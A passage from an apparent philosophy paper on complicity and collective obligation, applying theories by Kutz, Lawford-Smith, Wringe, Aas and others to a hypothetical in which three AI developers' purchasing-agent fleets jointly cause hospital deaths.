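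Jubb draws two tests of participation from cases of this kind. He borrows Bernard Williams's George, an unemployed chemist who takes a job in a weapons laboratory despite disapproving of its work, and adds two characters. Georgina studies how diseases spread, and her results happen to help weapons makers more than George's do. Geoff is a prisoner on whom the laboratory tests its germs. Jubb thinks only George participates. Georgina fails what Jubb calls the breadth criterion, because no project includes both her work and the military's, and the military's goals don't shape what she does. Geoff fails the criterion of joint authorship, because the laboratory uses him as a tool.

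Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves about their jobs without feeling any strain. She would ask whether an agent's account of their role is coherent, given the norms of their institution. Either approach can implicate developer A's staff in what A does. An engineer who tunes A's purchasing agents could not credibly claim to have nothing to do with hospital supplies. But Pauer-Studer's test requires the agent to belong to an institution, and A, B and C do not share one. For the three to be complicit with one another, they would need overlapping participatory intentions. A company can have intentions, because it has goals and a procedure for acting on them, but it is doubtful whether A intends to do its part in anything with B and C.

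### Harms with no joint act behind them

Kutz was aware that his principle has a limit. In *Problematic Accountability*, the online edition of the book's sixth chapter, Kutz (2010) observes that many of the most serious collective harms come from a "confluence of individual behavior" rather than concerted action. He calls these unstructured collective harms, and his chief example is environmental damage. Like a Dresden crewman, a polluter makes no significant difference alone. But the crewman took part in a raid on purpose, whereas polluters don't intend to take part in a collective act of pollution, so the usual basis for the Complicity Principle is missing.

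The joint harm case also appears to be an unstructured collective harm. A released its fleet to sell a service, and would have been glad if B and C had stayed out of the marketplace. A is more closely tied to the deaths than any one motorist is to climate change, since it takes only two fleets to cause them. But that closer tie makes no difference under Kutz's principle, which depends on what A intended.

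Kutz's alternative, as Francis (2020) reconstructs it in *Responsibility for Climate Change*, starts from the victims of pollution, who reasonably regard the polluters as a group that is harming them. Kutz wants to give the polluters reasons to see themselves the same way, and he appeals to two kinds of accountability. People bear symbolic accountability because of who they are. For example, someone who enjoys the benefits of a harmful practice may show too little concern for its victims. People bear quasi-participatory accountability when they identify with what a group does and can regard themselves as taking part in it, even though nobody coordinates them.

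In 2000, Kutz gave the example of an American driver who thinks about the damage that "I and my fellow American drivers do". The driver confirms an identity she already has, and this may move her to accept her part in the damage. By 2015 Kutz put more weight on how people's choices depend on one another. People buy large cars partly because other buyers have made such cars seem safe, stylish or prestigious. He concludes that the resulting emissions come from collective acts and not just parallel ones, and he hopes that a sense of collective guilt will draw people into schemes to reduce emissions.

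Francis finds this too quick. Iris Marion Young concluded nearly the opposite, that a choice everyone treats as normal is a poor target for blame. Besides, someone who buys an SUV for prestige might prefer that few other people could afford one, which is hardly an intention to drive SUVs together. To repair the argument, Francis says that the buyer depends on the survival of a culture in which SUVs bring prestige, and so intends to share in that culture and keep it going. He thinks this works better than an appeal to identity, because people who identify as American drivers may respond to criticism by banding together to protect their way of life. In 2014, Jubb had already doubted Kutz's own attempt to extend his theory to unstructured harms. Jubb thinks these harms fail the breadth criterion because no common project structures the contributors' intentions.

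Francis's version fits the developers better than it fits motorists. A can sell its fleet partly because B and C have accustomed hospitals to buying through agents. A would like fewer rivals, but it needs the practice to continue, much as the SUV buyer needs the prestige. Francis worries that an SUV owner may depend on only two or three neighbors to maintain the prestige, and that so few cars do very little harm. This worry doesn't apply to the three developers, because if A depends on even one rival to keep hospitals buying through agents, the two of them are already enough to cause the deaths.

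The resulting accountability would still be weaker than that of the Dresden crews, because buying supplies through agents is not wrong in itself and A helped keep the practice going without intending anyone's death. The problem about identity could also return, since companies that think of themselves as "the AI industry" might respond to the deaths by defending the industry together, as Kutz fears drivers would.

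### What the three rivals could be doing together

The case would be simpler if the developers shared a project in Kutz's original sense, and competition doesn't rule this out. In Collins's example, two tennis players cannot both win, but each intends to do her part in playing a match, and completing the match satisfies that intention whoever wins. If they insist on finishing although lightning is putting the ball boys in danger, they are endangering the ball boys together, and neither can excuse herself by saying that she was only trying to beat the other.

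Pauer-Studer distinguishes the rules that constitute a game from the rules that guide the people playing it. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but one who rejects the constitutive rules is not. Opponents in a match therefore both accept the constitutive rules before they start to compete.

Two filling stations fighting a price war on the same road watch each other at least as closely as tennis players do. But neither intends that they have a price war, and each would be delighted if the other closed, whereas a tennis player needs her opponent to stay for the match she came to play. If the stations' prices bankrupt a third station, both have contributed to its failure, but it would be odd to say that they were doing something together.

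Levine's example of the Washington Beltway is harder to classify. In the example, everyone on this ring road drives too fast, and at least one person dies every day. An average driver adds nothing to the danger and would slightly increase it by slowing down. Levine leaves open whether someone who drives to work at 70 miles an hour is complicit in the deaths. The drivers adjust to one another's speed, but they aren't working together to keep traffic fast, so I'm inclined to place them nearer to the filling stations.

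The race to build AI is closer to a price war if A would carry on as before, and welcome its rivals' exit, were B and C to shut down tomorrow. Companies also have no constitutive rules that make their rivalry a race, and a developer that stops is not abandoning an event that the others need it to finish.

The best argument that rivals do act together rests on common norms. Suppose the three developers publish scores on the same benchmarks and issue the same kinds of safety documents. Salomone-Sehr denies that acting together requires shared intentions. On his account, people act together if their activities conform to a plan and the plan helps explain why they conform. Industry norms might be such a plan, and so might the marketplace's rules, which all three fleets follow when they place orders.

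However, this is an account of acting together, and using it to decide complicity would make complicity far too broad here. Human buyers who follow the marketplace's rules would also be acting together with the fleets, and nobody would hold them accountable for the deaths. It seems more reasonable that rivals who share norms act together only in what those norms govern. If the norms are about reporting benchmark scores, the developers jointly maintain a way of reporting, and might share accountability if it misled hospitals. A norm of testing each fleet only by itself would be much more directly connected to the harm. If each developer followed that norm as its part in maintaining an industry standard, and relied on the others to do the same, Kutz's original principle could apply to all three.

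Belonging to an industry is not enough to make a company complicit in its wrongs. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of a 2013 book, distinguishes complicity from merely "consorting" with wrongdoers or being physically close to them, neither of which contributes causally to the wrong. A bolder suggestion is that the industry is the wrongdoer and each company its accomplice. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, considers this idea for the arms trade, where a single dealer seems to play only a tiny part. He allows that a collectivity can be the principal wrongdoer, but warns that we will find far too many such cases if we start with the wrongs that will happen anyway and then look for people connected to them. Applied to AI developers, the suggestion also assumes what is in dispute, that an industry with no joint decision procedure can do wrong.

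Building advanced AI is a more promising candidate for a shared project. The developers' goals conflict if each wants only to be first, but they overlap in Kutz's sense if each wants advanced AI to exist no matter who builds it. Each would also have to see its work as part of a common effort, since two people who dig for the same treasure are not necessarily digging together. Even then, the project may be too general to account for the deaths. The military's goals shape George's experiments in detail, whereas the goal of building advanced AI does very little to determine how many purchasing agents to run in a marketplace.

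### Replacing or supplementing intention

Lawson would drop the requirement of a shared project. In one of his examples, which has the same structure as the joint harm case, three attackers each stab a victim. Any two of the wounds would have been fatal, but no single one would. Kutz's principle covers the attackers because they conspired. It does not cover motorists, and Lawson thinks it should. In his version, I must answer for other people's acts if I "knowingly contribute to a harmful outcome that results from our collective contributions". He argues that responsibility should depend on how people ought to understand their actions, not on how they actually do, so it can be enough that someone could reasonably be expected to recognize their contribution.

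This principle would cover A, B and C if they knew, or should have known, that their fleets could be dangerous together. But it may also cover too many other cases. In *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, Jubb describes a neighborhood where people switch to a new supermarket and the small shops close, leaving their owners in poverty. The customers might foresee this, but Jubb denies that they owe the shopkeepers anything special and thinks society as a whole should provide a safety net. Lawson can reply that remote contributors bear very little responsibility, and that some have a good justification for what they do. Neither reply would help a company that sold purchasing agents to hospitals and had been warned about the danger.

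For Lawson, responsibility also comes in degrees, which depend first on how closely someone's role commits them to the harmful outcome, and only then on how much they caused within that role. In Kutz's land mine company, the vice-president for sales is therefore more responsible than the shipping clerk, however many hours the clerk works. By the same reasoning, a developer that designed its fleet for hospital purchasing might deserve more blame than one whose customers had adapted a general-purpose agent, even if the second developer's fleet placed more orders.

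Lawson's claim that people remain blameworthy whether or not they succeed in making a causal contribution is hard to accept. In Kutz's theory, the crewman who bombs a field is connected to the raid by his intention. If neither intention nor causation is necessary, only knowledge remains, and many people know about a harm without being implicated in it. Lawson's principle is more plausible if "contribute" keeps its causal meaning.

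Brülde, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, keep causation but broaden it for unstructured collective harms. They include causation as production, in which a cause helps bring about its effect through an actual process, even if the effect would have occurred without that cause. They add conditions of voluntariness and foreseeability, and further criteria from the literature on moral taint, which concerns how one agent's wrongs can stain others associated with that agent. The joint harm case seems to fit, because A's orders were part of the process that sent drugs to the wrong places, A chose to release the fleet, and the warnings of 2026 made the danger foreseeable.

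Gardner holds that complicity requires a causal contribution. On his view, an accomplice makes a difference through someone else's wrong, and an attempt to help that has no effect is only a failed attempt. Gardner thinks Kutz abandons the causal view too quickly, and he had already criticized Kutz's book in a 2004 review. Levine, who says he knows Kutz very well, answers that the review misreads the book. Kutz accepts that people who directly cause a harm owe special kinds of accountability, and he treats complicity as an additional layer.

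Levine's answer shows that Kutz doesn't ignore causation, but it doesn't explain why we need the additional layer. Atenasio (2018), in *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, argues that the prominent theories based on intention give no compelling reason why participation should make someone responsible for what other members do. Eriksson (2019), in *Omitting to Emit*, goes further and calls complicity redundant, because in every supposed case the agent either wrongfully causes harm or does nothing wrong. That is hard to believe of the crewman who bombed a field, but much easier to accept in the joint harm case, where each developer's fleet is a cause of the deaths and we can blame the developer for that.

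On Gardner's account, competition could also make a developer complicit. Suppose A's early release led B and C to skip safety tests they would otherwise have run. A would then have contributed to their wrongs as well as committing its own, without sharing any project with them. To establish this, we would need evidence of why B and C skipped the tests.

Developer A might argue that a less careful company would have taken its place. Thompson rejected this excuse for officials, and Gardner gives another reason to distrust it. An arms dealer who makes a sale may prevent a competitor from making it, but this can justify his sale only if he made it for that reason, and most arms dealers plainly don't. A developer might have acted for that reason, and the records of its decision could show whether it did.

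Jubb's paper on contribution is about who should bear the costs of a harm, which he separates from who deserves blame. In organized groups, he thinks, contribution is the wrong basis for sharing costs. An incompetent concentration camp guard may contribute less than nothing to the running of the camp, but is liable because of the role he tries to perform. Contribution works better for agents who act without coordination, such as factories that each discharge waste into the same river. If one factory produces 80 percent of the waste and another 20 percent, they should divide the costs in that proportion, even if the total was four times what it took to kill the fish. He bases this on each factory's ability to control its own discharge at a reasonable cost.

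This fits the case of rival developers well. If A ran half the agents in the marketplace, it could owe half the compensation, and nobody would have to work out which orders led to which deaths. Jubb adds that the payments must not be crippling and that the threat of liability must not do too much damage of its own. Doctors who had to pay in full for every mistake would avoid risky but valuable treatments, and developers might likewise withdraw agents that hospitals need. He also requires that contributors could have avoided contributing without great sacrifice, which may not be true of a company under heavy competitive pressure.

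These causal approaches have more trouble with the joint omission case. Failing to adopt a cap is not part of a process that produces a harm, as placing orders is, and there is no obvious way to measure each developer's share of a missing rule. Gardner's view is more useful here because he counts failing to prevent someone else's wrong as a possible form of complicity, depending partly on how well placed one was to prevent it. A could not force B and C to cap their fleets, but it could have proposed that all three do so. Yet A can be complicit only if B and C did something wrong. If B had no obligation to cap its fleet while the others left theirs uncapped, its failure to do so was not a wrong, and A could not be complicit in it.

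## Lawford-Smith's 2015 argument that an unorganized group has no obligations

In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith argues that it is a mistake to say that an unorganized group ought to do something, such as that humanity must stop climate change or that the affluent must end poverty. Such a group cannot act, and saying that it ought to usually doesn't tell its members what each of them should do. The same objection applies to saying that the three developers ought to cap their fleets together if none of them has to do so alone.

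### The argument from ability

In numbered steps, the argument is this:

1. If a group has an obligation to do something, the group can do it.
2. A group can do something, in the sense that matters for obligation, only if it can try to do it and would probably succeed if it tried.
3. Only an agent can try to do anything.
4. An unorganized group is not an agent.
5. Therefore, an unorganized group has no obligations.

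The first premise is that ought implies can. The second is that "can" here refers to an agent's ability and opportunity, not just to what the laws of nature allow. Lawford-Smith imagines a student who misses a protest against rising fees because a flatmate has locked her in the bathroom. The laws of nature allow her to be at the protest, but she lacks the opportunity. To find out whether an agent is able to do something, we ask whether it would succeed if it tried, with a probability above one half or whatever threshold suits the context. Lawford-Smith thinks we cannot apply this test to "university students" as a group, because it's hard to say what the group's trying would consist of. Unlike a company, a mere set of students has nothing that works like an intention.

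Even without the reference to trying, Lawford-Smith argues, a group can do something only if it can do it reliably. Her example is a cattle farm that will go out of business if fewer than 60 percent of its regular customers place an order this month. The customers don't know each other. By chance, some fall ill, some travel, some get their food elsewhere, and the farm closes. In a very weak sense the customers could close the farm, since they did. But a little bad weather would have kept a few travelers at home and saved it, so nobody would say on this basis that the customers had been able to close it. The other side could reply that an unorganized group might turn out to be reliable.

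### How little a collective needs

The fourth premise depends on where the line between organized and unorganized groups falls, and Lawford-Smith sets the bar low. Pettit and Schweikard had required the members of a group agent to act jointly in setting up its goals, its judgments and its roles. Lawford-Smith objects that one person can do much of this on the group's behalf, and replaces their conditions with three weaker ones:

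- Someone, alone or with others, establishes goals that don't conflict and are meant to be common, and a procedure for assigning roles that serve those goals.
- At least two individuals intend the goals, the procedure and its outputs to bear on their own decisions.
- At least one of the people involved assigns roles to the members by that procedure.

Suppose A drafts a plan under which each company runs at most a thousand agents in the marketplace, with a procedure for revising that number. A can meet the first and third conditions alone, but the second requires at least one rival to take the plan into account when setting its own numbers. Even if a collective existed, it could fail to produce the cap, because members may still act against a group's decisions. If A and B formed a collective without C, it could not produce the cap at all.

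### The broken-down car

Suppose you and two friends come across a broken-down car that takes all three of you to push-start. Your friends dislike the driver and make clear that they won't help. Lawford-Smith thinks you have no obligation to push ineffectually by yourself, but that you ought to push if your friends do or if they signal that they are willing to. "We should push the car" therefore gives you a conditional obligation at most.

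In two kinds of case, a claim about the group does reduce to an unconditional claim about every member. In an example of the first, a supermarket will stop offering plastic bags only if no customer complains, so "The customers should not complain" means that each customer should not complain. In an example of the second, a charity asks the world for enough money to buy malaria nets for everyone who needs one. Each donation buys more nets whatever other people give, so the charity is in effect asking each person to donate.

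The supermarket case is puzzling because, like the car case, it needs everybody to do their part. The two seem to differ in what each person knows and how much they give up by doing their part. You know that your friends won't push, whereas a customer has no reason to assume that someone else will complain, and loses almost nothing by keeping quiet even if someone does. If you learned that another customer had already complained, your silence would be as pointless as pushing the car alone. So this reduction seems to hold only as long as everyone else might still do their part.

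The common rule also works only if every developer follows it, but capping a fleet alone is a sacrifice, unlike keeping quiet in a supermarket. In this respect the joint omission case is like the car case, except that nobody has been asked to push, so nobody has refused. On Lawford-Smith's view, A ought to cap its fleet if B and C cap theirs or show that they will, and the same goes for B and C. The condition is never met, so none of the three violates its obligation, and the patients die. This seems to excuse the developers too easily. Lawford-Smith responds by giving each member a separate duty to take steps toward forming a group that can act, while most of her critics want to assign the obligation to the group.

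### People who act together unprompted

The hardest case for this argument is what Lawford-Smith calls mutual responsiveness. An example is a group of prisoners in forced-labor camps who all come from a culture that prizes being prepared to die for one's own freedom and that of others. They have no way of communicating or planning, but if any one of them disobeys an order, all the others will take this as the moment to rise up. The uprising would happen under almost any similar conditions, whereas the closure of the farm was a fluke. If that reliability is enough to say that a group can do something, these prisoners can rebel together, and the argument's second premise is false.

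Lawford-Smith's first answer is that such prisoners are already a collective, though an unusual one. Social norms assign roles, the threat to shared values supplies the goal, and each person's character ensures that the goal affects their decisions. Her second answer, which she is more sure of, is that we can explain the case entirely in terms of individuals. Responsiveness is a property of a person. For example, a responsive student who sees others painting signs for a protest starts attaching the finished signs to lengths of wood without anyone telling her to. Adding that "the students" had an obligation would give her no further guidance.

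If norms can replace a decision procedure, as the first answer holds, then many groups without a procedure are organized after all, much as Bates thought Held's strangers were. We would have to study an industry's norms, as well as its meetings, before we could call it unorganized. The second answer doesn't change which groups count as organized, but it commits Lawford-Smith to finding an individual failure wherever a group seems to have fallen short. Some of her critics have built cases in which that is difficult.

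She also points out that mutual responsiveness works only if people share a goal and each has roughly the same thing to do, or knows who does what. The three developers would qualify if a cap by any one of them reliably led the other two to adopt the same cap. Nothing in the joint omission case suggests that it would, and competition makes it less likely.

### Wringe and Pinkert on what several agents can do

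Bill Wringe has attacked the argument twice. *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (Wringe 2010) denies that something must already be an agent to have an obligation. If I owe you money and my wallet is empty, I am still able to pay in the sense that matters, as long as I can go to the bank. Similarly, Wringe thinks a group that could organize itself is already able to do whatever it could do once organized.

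This raises the question of whom we are addressing when we tell such a group what it ought to do. Wringe answers that an obligation can belong to one party and be addressed to another. When we say that very young children at a theater must not make a lot of noise, we are addressing their parents, who then have to keep the children quiet, which is not the same as being quiet themselves. Or suppose that the German people in 1945 had an obligation to hold the Nazi leaders legally liable. No individual could do that, and no German state existed that could. The obligation would have been addressed to individual Germans, who would have had to help build a just legal system. By the same reasoning, the obligation to adopt a common rule would belong to the set of developers but be addressed to A, B and C, who would have to create a way of adopting one.

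The analogy with children is imperfect, because a parent can usually quiet a child, whereas no single developer can make the set do anything. In practice, Wringe and Lawford-Smith ask much the same of each developer, but they disagree about why. Wringe holds that the members must organize because the group has an obligation, while Lawford-Smith holds that they must because of the good an organized group could achieve.

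Wringe's second objection, in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2020), is to the second premise. Wringe argues that Lawford-Smith considers only the "can" that applies to a single agent and overlooks the "can" that applies to several people together. "The students surrounded the building" can be true although no single student surrounded it. Similarly, several people may be able to lift what none of them could lift alone, like the passers-by who freed the motorcyclist.

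To decide which "can" matters for obligation, Wringe looks at excuses. In Wringe's example, a boat is sinking near the shore. The crew could land it if all the swimmers got off, but they are too busy keeping it afloat to organize anyone. The swimmers could easily reach land, but no single swimmer could save the boat by leaving it, and there is no time to set up a way of deciding as a group. If the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers cannot excuse themselves by saying, "We could not have saved them, because we were not an agent," since they obviously could have saved them.

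This seems right, and it shows that being unorganized is not in itself an excuse, but not that the swimmers had an obligation as a group. Lawford-Smith could say that each swimmer ought to have jumped, since what to do was obvious and the same for all. Wringe calls the group obligation an attractive but not compulsory explanation, and claims only to have removed an objection to such obligations.

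Felix Pinkert also thinks that unorganized agents can have a joint obligation if they can fulfill it together, but his account of joint ability is stricter. As Wringe describes it, agents are immediately able to do something together if exactly one salient pattern of action would achieve it and each believes that her own part in that pattern is needed. They may also be able to do it in stages, if each step makes the next possible and they believe that it does. Three developers who all saw a cap of a thousand agents as the only way to end the danger could adopt it immediately. If they were divided among a cap, joint tests and a halt mechanism, they could not, but they might be able to meet and choose one of the three.

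Wringe rejects the requirement about belief. A father who has promised to bring his son a birthday present from a trip is still bound by the promise even if it never occurred to him that he had a free half-day for shopping. Worse, if a group loses its obligation when its members stop seeing a solution, any member can escape a burdensome obligation by demoralizing the others. This objection is especially strong when the members are companies. Under Pinkert's conditions, a developer that spent a year telling everyone that rivals can never agree on limits would be helping to free all three developers, including itself, from any obligation to agree.

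### Obligations that several agents share

Anne Schwenkenbecher can accept that an unorganized group is not an agent. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, she defends duties that several individuals hold jointly, as three tenants can owe one rent. These duties belong neither to a group agent nor to each individual separately. She denies the argument's assumption that if the three developers have an obligation, a single entity must have it. Wringe notes that she doesn't extend joint duties to humanity as a whole, whose members cannot coordinate well enough.

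Her later conditions, in *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations* (2021), include a morally significant problem that the agents can address only together. Conscientious deliberation must also lead all or enough of them to believe that the same available option is morally best. This is weaker than Held's requirement that the right action be obvious, since finding it may take careful thought.

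Gunnar Björnsson's *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014) goes further in separating obligation from joint action. It describes three people, Alice, Bertha and Claudia, who live around a lake and have just learned that the solvent they use when painting their boats is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of them stop using it. The joint harm case has the same structure. If Bertha and Claudia go on polluting, Alice cannot save the fish, and if both stop, the fish will live whatever Alice does. So it is doubtful that Alice has an obligation to save the fish, though the three together seem to have one.

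Björnsson explains this with a general definition. You have an obligation to do something if and only if having the concern that morality can reasonably require of you would ensure, in a normal way, that you do it. The "you" can be plural. If Alice, Bertha and Claudia all cared as they should, they would save the fish, and no agent besides the three of them would need to care.

The three also don't have to try to save the fish together. In one version of the case, each expects the fish to die anyway but stops polluting because she doesn't want to help kill them, and the fish survive. Björnsson thinks the three have done what they were obliged to do, though none of them meant to act with the others. If he is right, the second premise is mistaken, because it makes obligation depend on trying.

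Another version of the case is a bigger problem for Lawford-Smith's claim that there are only individual duties. Each of the three refuses to stop polluting and knows that the other two refuse as well, and that the fish would die slightly sooner if only one of them stopped. Each then has a reason to carry on, and it seems that none has an obligation to stop. Björnsson still holds that the three ought to save the fish, since their refusal shows only that they don't care enough. Similarly, A could make matters worse by capping its fleet if its customers moved to B and C, whose agents were more dangerous.

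Lawford-Smith could reply that each polluter has also failed individually, by not showing the others that she would stop if they did. Björnsson agrees that people are obligated to show their readiness when knowing about one another's readiness would make an important end more likely. So an individual failure usually accompanies the shared one, and the two philosophers disagree less than it first appears. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, concludes that the most promising accounts base a group's obligations on demands on individual agents, whereas Lawford-Smith would say that there are only the individual demands and no group obligation.

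### Aas on standing ready

In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Sean Aas (2015) asks what would excuse a member of a group from doing their part. If nobody had to act unless the others did, badly motivated members could release one another from their obligations. Aas imagines a tow-truck company in which nobody cares about the job. The driver doesn't hitch up the car because the owner hasn't provided a lot for it, and the owner doesn't provide one because the driver won't drive. Under that rule, nobody is obliged to do anything about the tows they have agreed to carry out.

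In a 2012 paper about organized groups, Lawford-Smith proposed that members must do their part unless they reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas tests this proposal on the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. Only the guards can remove him, no guard can do it alone, and surveillance prevents them from conspiring. A guard who strikes first and gets no help will suffer horribly. A guard can't be confident that the others would join him, but he has no good reason to believe that they wouldn't, since they seem to be decent men. Surely he does not have to strike first, but the proposal doesn't excuse him, because he doesn't reasonably believe that too few others would help.

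Next, suppose that some of the guards are less decent than they seem and would falter if an attempt began. They are as unsure as the others whether their fellow guards will act, but only the guards who would join in have an excuse for waiting. Aas concludes that a member is excused only if it reasonably doubts that the others will act and is ready to act if they do.

From this, Aas builds a test for the whole group. A group has an obligation if and only if its members ought to be ready to do their part once they are sufficiently sure of the others, and the group would be likely enough to act if they were all ready. The group does not already need a decision procedure to pass. Aas accepts that only agents have obligations, but he thinks a group that passes counts as an agent.

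Aas therefore denies the fourth premise by arguing that unorganized groups can try to do things. In his example, strangers on a beach search frantically for a way to reach a drowning swimmer together, but find none in time. It seems true that they tried to save her. Yet no individual tried to save her, because each knew that this was impossible alone. Each tried only to help, just as someone who helps you train for a race is not trying to win it. Blomberg and Petersson (2020) make a similar reply to Lawford-Smith, that several agents can try together. Aas admits that ordinary speech could be misleading here, but he thinks his opponents have to show that it is.

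Aas's opening example is closer to the developers' situation than any beach example. When Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in 1939, the other great powers were well-organized agents, but they had no effective way of acting together because the League of Nations barely functioned. Aas first lists these powers among the unorganized groups that probably had an obligation to act, but he is more cautious by the end of the paper. He says that internal political troubles may have left many of the governments unable to do their part, in which case their inaction was very bad but not wrong.

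A developer might similarly claim that its investors would never let it accept a cap. Aas's discussion of another example suggests how to judge this claim. Lawford-Smith had argued that the German army could not have assassinated Hitler because its officers distrusted one another too much to signal their willingness. Aas replies that this depends on what the officers could have done about the distrust. If they could have communicated by giving up an outdated code of honor and lying to the secret police, they may have been obligated to do that first. Likewise, a board that has never argued for a cap to its investors cannot justifiably claim that they have made it unable to act.

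If the boards can act, each can resolve to cap its fleet if the others do the same, and the lives at stake seem to give each sufficient reason to do so. The remaining question is whether three ready companies would be likely to act. Aas's test assumes that the companies are willing, so the low odds that three doubtful companies would all accept a cap are not relevant here. But if each developer will cap its fleet only after the other two have done so, none will ever start. Aas, following Robert Goodin, allows that each may have to be ready to act on the others' readiness, without waiting for them to act. The companies could do this through a contract that takes effect once all three have signed it.

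### Collins on ability without obligation

Most philosophers in this debate think that unorganized groups have both abilities and obligations, or neither. Collins (2023), in *Abilities and Obligations*, gives a fuller defense of separating the two. On her analysis, a group that is not an agent can produce an outcome if each member can act in a way that forms part of a pattern across the group, and that pattern would robustly secure the outcome. People who buy and sell milk can standardize its price in this sense, though few of them think about the market as a whole. Fifty philosophers at a conference cannot all hit the bull's-eye at darts tonight, because each can throw toward it but they would all hit it only by luck.

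The analysis has no condition about trying or belief, and unlike Pinkert's, it doesn't require a single salient pattern. Collins finds that requirement strange, because having many ways to produce an outcome is normally a reason to credit a group with the ability to produce it. The three developers easily meet the analysis's conditions, since each can cap its fleet and the three caps would remove the danger.

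But Collins argues that an obligation must be able to guide a decision, and that a group without a commitment to make its attitudes consistent does not make decisions. She considers the suggestion that people decide together when each commits to something on condition that the other does, as when you say you will go for a walk if I will, and I say that then I will too. She compares this to two drivers in traffic who each resolve to turn left if the other does. If both turn, each driver has made a decision, and there is no further decision that belongs to the pair. The same would be true of three boards that passed conditional resolutions in the way Aas requires.

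Collins limits her conclusion to large groups. If aliens broadcast the command "halt climate change" to everyone on Earth, no individual could use it as a guide to action, because it demands far more than any one person can decide. She allows that joint obligations may be more plausible for two people, and she leaves open whether small groups can have them. Three developers are much closer in number to a pair than to all of humanity. If a regulator told them to agree on a cap, each board would know which two companies to contact. Collins's objection to shared obligations therefore has little force against Schwenkenbecher's view of this case, but her example of the drivers still counts against treating the set itself as a decision-maker, however small it is.

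### Verdicts on the joint omission case

The gap between these views depends on how much the developers agree about the remedy. In the first version below, all three believe a particular cap would end the danger, but nobody proposes it. In the second, they know something must be done but favor different remedies.

| View | They agree on the cap, but nobody proposes it | They favor different remedies |
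|---|---|---|
| Lawford-Smith | The set has no obligation. Each developer should cap its fleet if the others do or show that they will. | The set has no obligation. No developer has to adopt a remedy that is futile alone. |
| Wringe | The set should adopt the cap, and its members should organize. | The set should still remove the danger. |
| Pinkert | The three should adopt the cap. | They have an obligation only if they see a first step that would lead to a remedy. |
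| Schwenkenbecher | The three probably share an obligation to adopt the cap. | They share one only if conscientious deliberation brings them to the same answer. |
| Björnsson | The three share an obligation to adopt the cap. | They share one if proper concern would lead them to settle on a remedy. |
| Aas | The set should adopt the cap, if ready companies would probably do so. | The set has an obligation if ready companies would probably settle on a remedy. |
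| Collins | The set can adopt the cap. Whether the three share an obligation is open. | The set can still remove the danger, and the same question is open. |

Only Lawford-Smith and Wringe can answer the second version firmly without knowing more about the companies, and they give opposite answers. For most of the others, it matters whether three well-meaning developers would settle their dispute. A company that makes the dispute harder to settle could therefore weaken the case for an obligation. This is less of a problem for Björnsson and Aas than for Pinkert, because they ask what the companies would do if they cared or were ready, and a company that spreads doubt to avoid a cap neither cares nor is ready.

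Aas and Lawford-Smith also disagree about cases where one developer behaves well. Suppose A publicly offers to sign a binding cap, and B and C ignore the offer. Aas would say that A has met its own obligation, since it is ready to cooperate and has good reason to doubt that the others will, but that the three together have still failed to meet theirs. For Lawford-Smith, only B and C have failed, because the set had no obligation to violate. The set could still deserve blame for the deaths, but only if blame does not require an earlier obligation.

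## Whether an unorganized group can be blamed without having had an obligation

Lawford-Smith defends the symmetry principle, which holds that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if it had an obligation not to perform it. Combined with her argument about ability, this implies that an unorganized group can never deserve blame. On this view, each of Held's passengers may have done wrong, but the group did not, and the same would be true of three rival developers.

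### A hundred people and a small lake

In her example, a different person drops litter into a very small lake on each of a hundred consecutive days, and by the hundredth day the pollution has killed the fish. The litterers don't know about one another, none of them wants to hurt the fish, and each has good reason to think that nobody else litters there. Lawford-Smith concludes that the group is not responsible for the loss of the fish, although it seems natural to say that they polluted the lake and so are responsible. By the symmetry principle, they could be responsible only if they had an obligation as a group not to pollute the lake, and she finds nothing there that could have had this obligation, only a hundred people who happened to behave alike.

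Someone could also use the same principle to argue from blame to obligation. Suppose university students fail to protest against a rise in fees, and the fees go up. If the students are responsible for this as a group, they must have had an obligation to protest. Lawford-Smith thinks such reasoning partly explains why people believe in these obligations. Anyone who accepts the symmetry principle therefore has to decide whether they are surer that the group deserves blame or that it had no obligation. People who share Held's reaction to the subway car may well be surer about the blame.

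Lawford-Smith defends the principle on the ground that it is unfair to blame people, punish them or make them pay for doing something they had no obligation not to do. She also accepts the converse, that whoever violates an obligation not to do something is responsible for having done it. Collins gives an example that counts against the converse, in which someone pours poison for a friend with good reason to think it is gin. But the argument about the lake doesn't depend on the converse.

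If the group is not responsible, only the individual litterers can be blamed. Lawford-Smith thinks we can blame each of them only in proportion to what they contributed, which means blaming them for littering. She admits that a hundred people's blame for littering will very likely add up to less than the loss of the fish warrants, since that loss permanently deprives everyone who would have used the lake. She concludes from this that holding the group responsible would be useless, because we could not pass any more blame on to its members. But a defender of Held could reply that the group is responsible for the remainder.

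Lawford-Smith accepts a similarly unwelcome consequence in cases like Held's. When twenty witnesses watch a fatal beating that any combination of them could have stopped, we want to say that they failed together. On her view, we can lament the suffering and blame individuals for not trying to organize, but we can't call the suffering "avoidable", because no agent had control over it. She concedes that this is dissatisfying, but replies that dissatisfaction doesn't justify saying something false. It is hard to see why calling the suffering avoidable would be false, though. The witnesses could have prevented the death by doing things that each of them was able to do, which is not true of a death in an earthquake.

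The lake is also a poor test of whether organization matters, because the litterers have another excuse. They didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, that the fish were in danger. Lawford-Smith says that something like innocent ignorance would probably excuse the group even if the symmetry principle were false. Suppose a sign by the water shows a running count and warns that the hundredth piece of litter will kill the fish. People who litter after reading it are to blame for more than littering, and much of the shortfall disappears. AI developers have been more like these people since the 2026 warnings about agents that are safe only in isolation.

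Zimmerman's distinction between the degree and the scope of responsibility, which Lawford-Smith mentions, makes the shortfall look even less troubling. If two people shoot at the same victim and only one hits, Zimmerman would say that they are responsible to the same degree, since they did the same thing with the same intention. But the scope of their responsibility differs, because only one of them is responsible for a death. By the same reasoning, a litterer's responsibility might include the loss of the fish even if the amount of blame is small. Somebody could then be responsible for that loss even if the hundred amounts of blame didn't add up to the value of the fish.

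### Blaming a group for its members' wrongs

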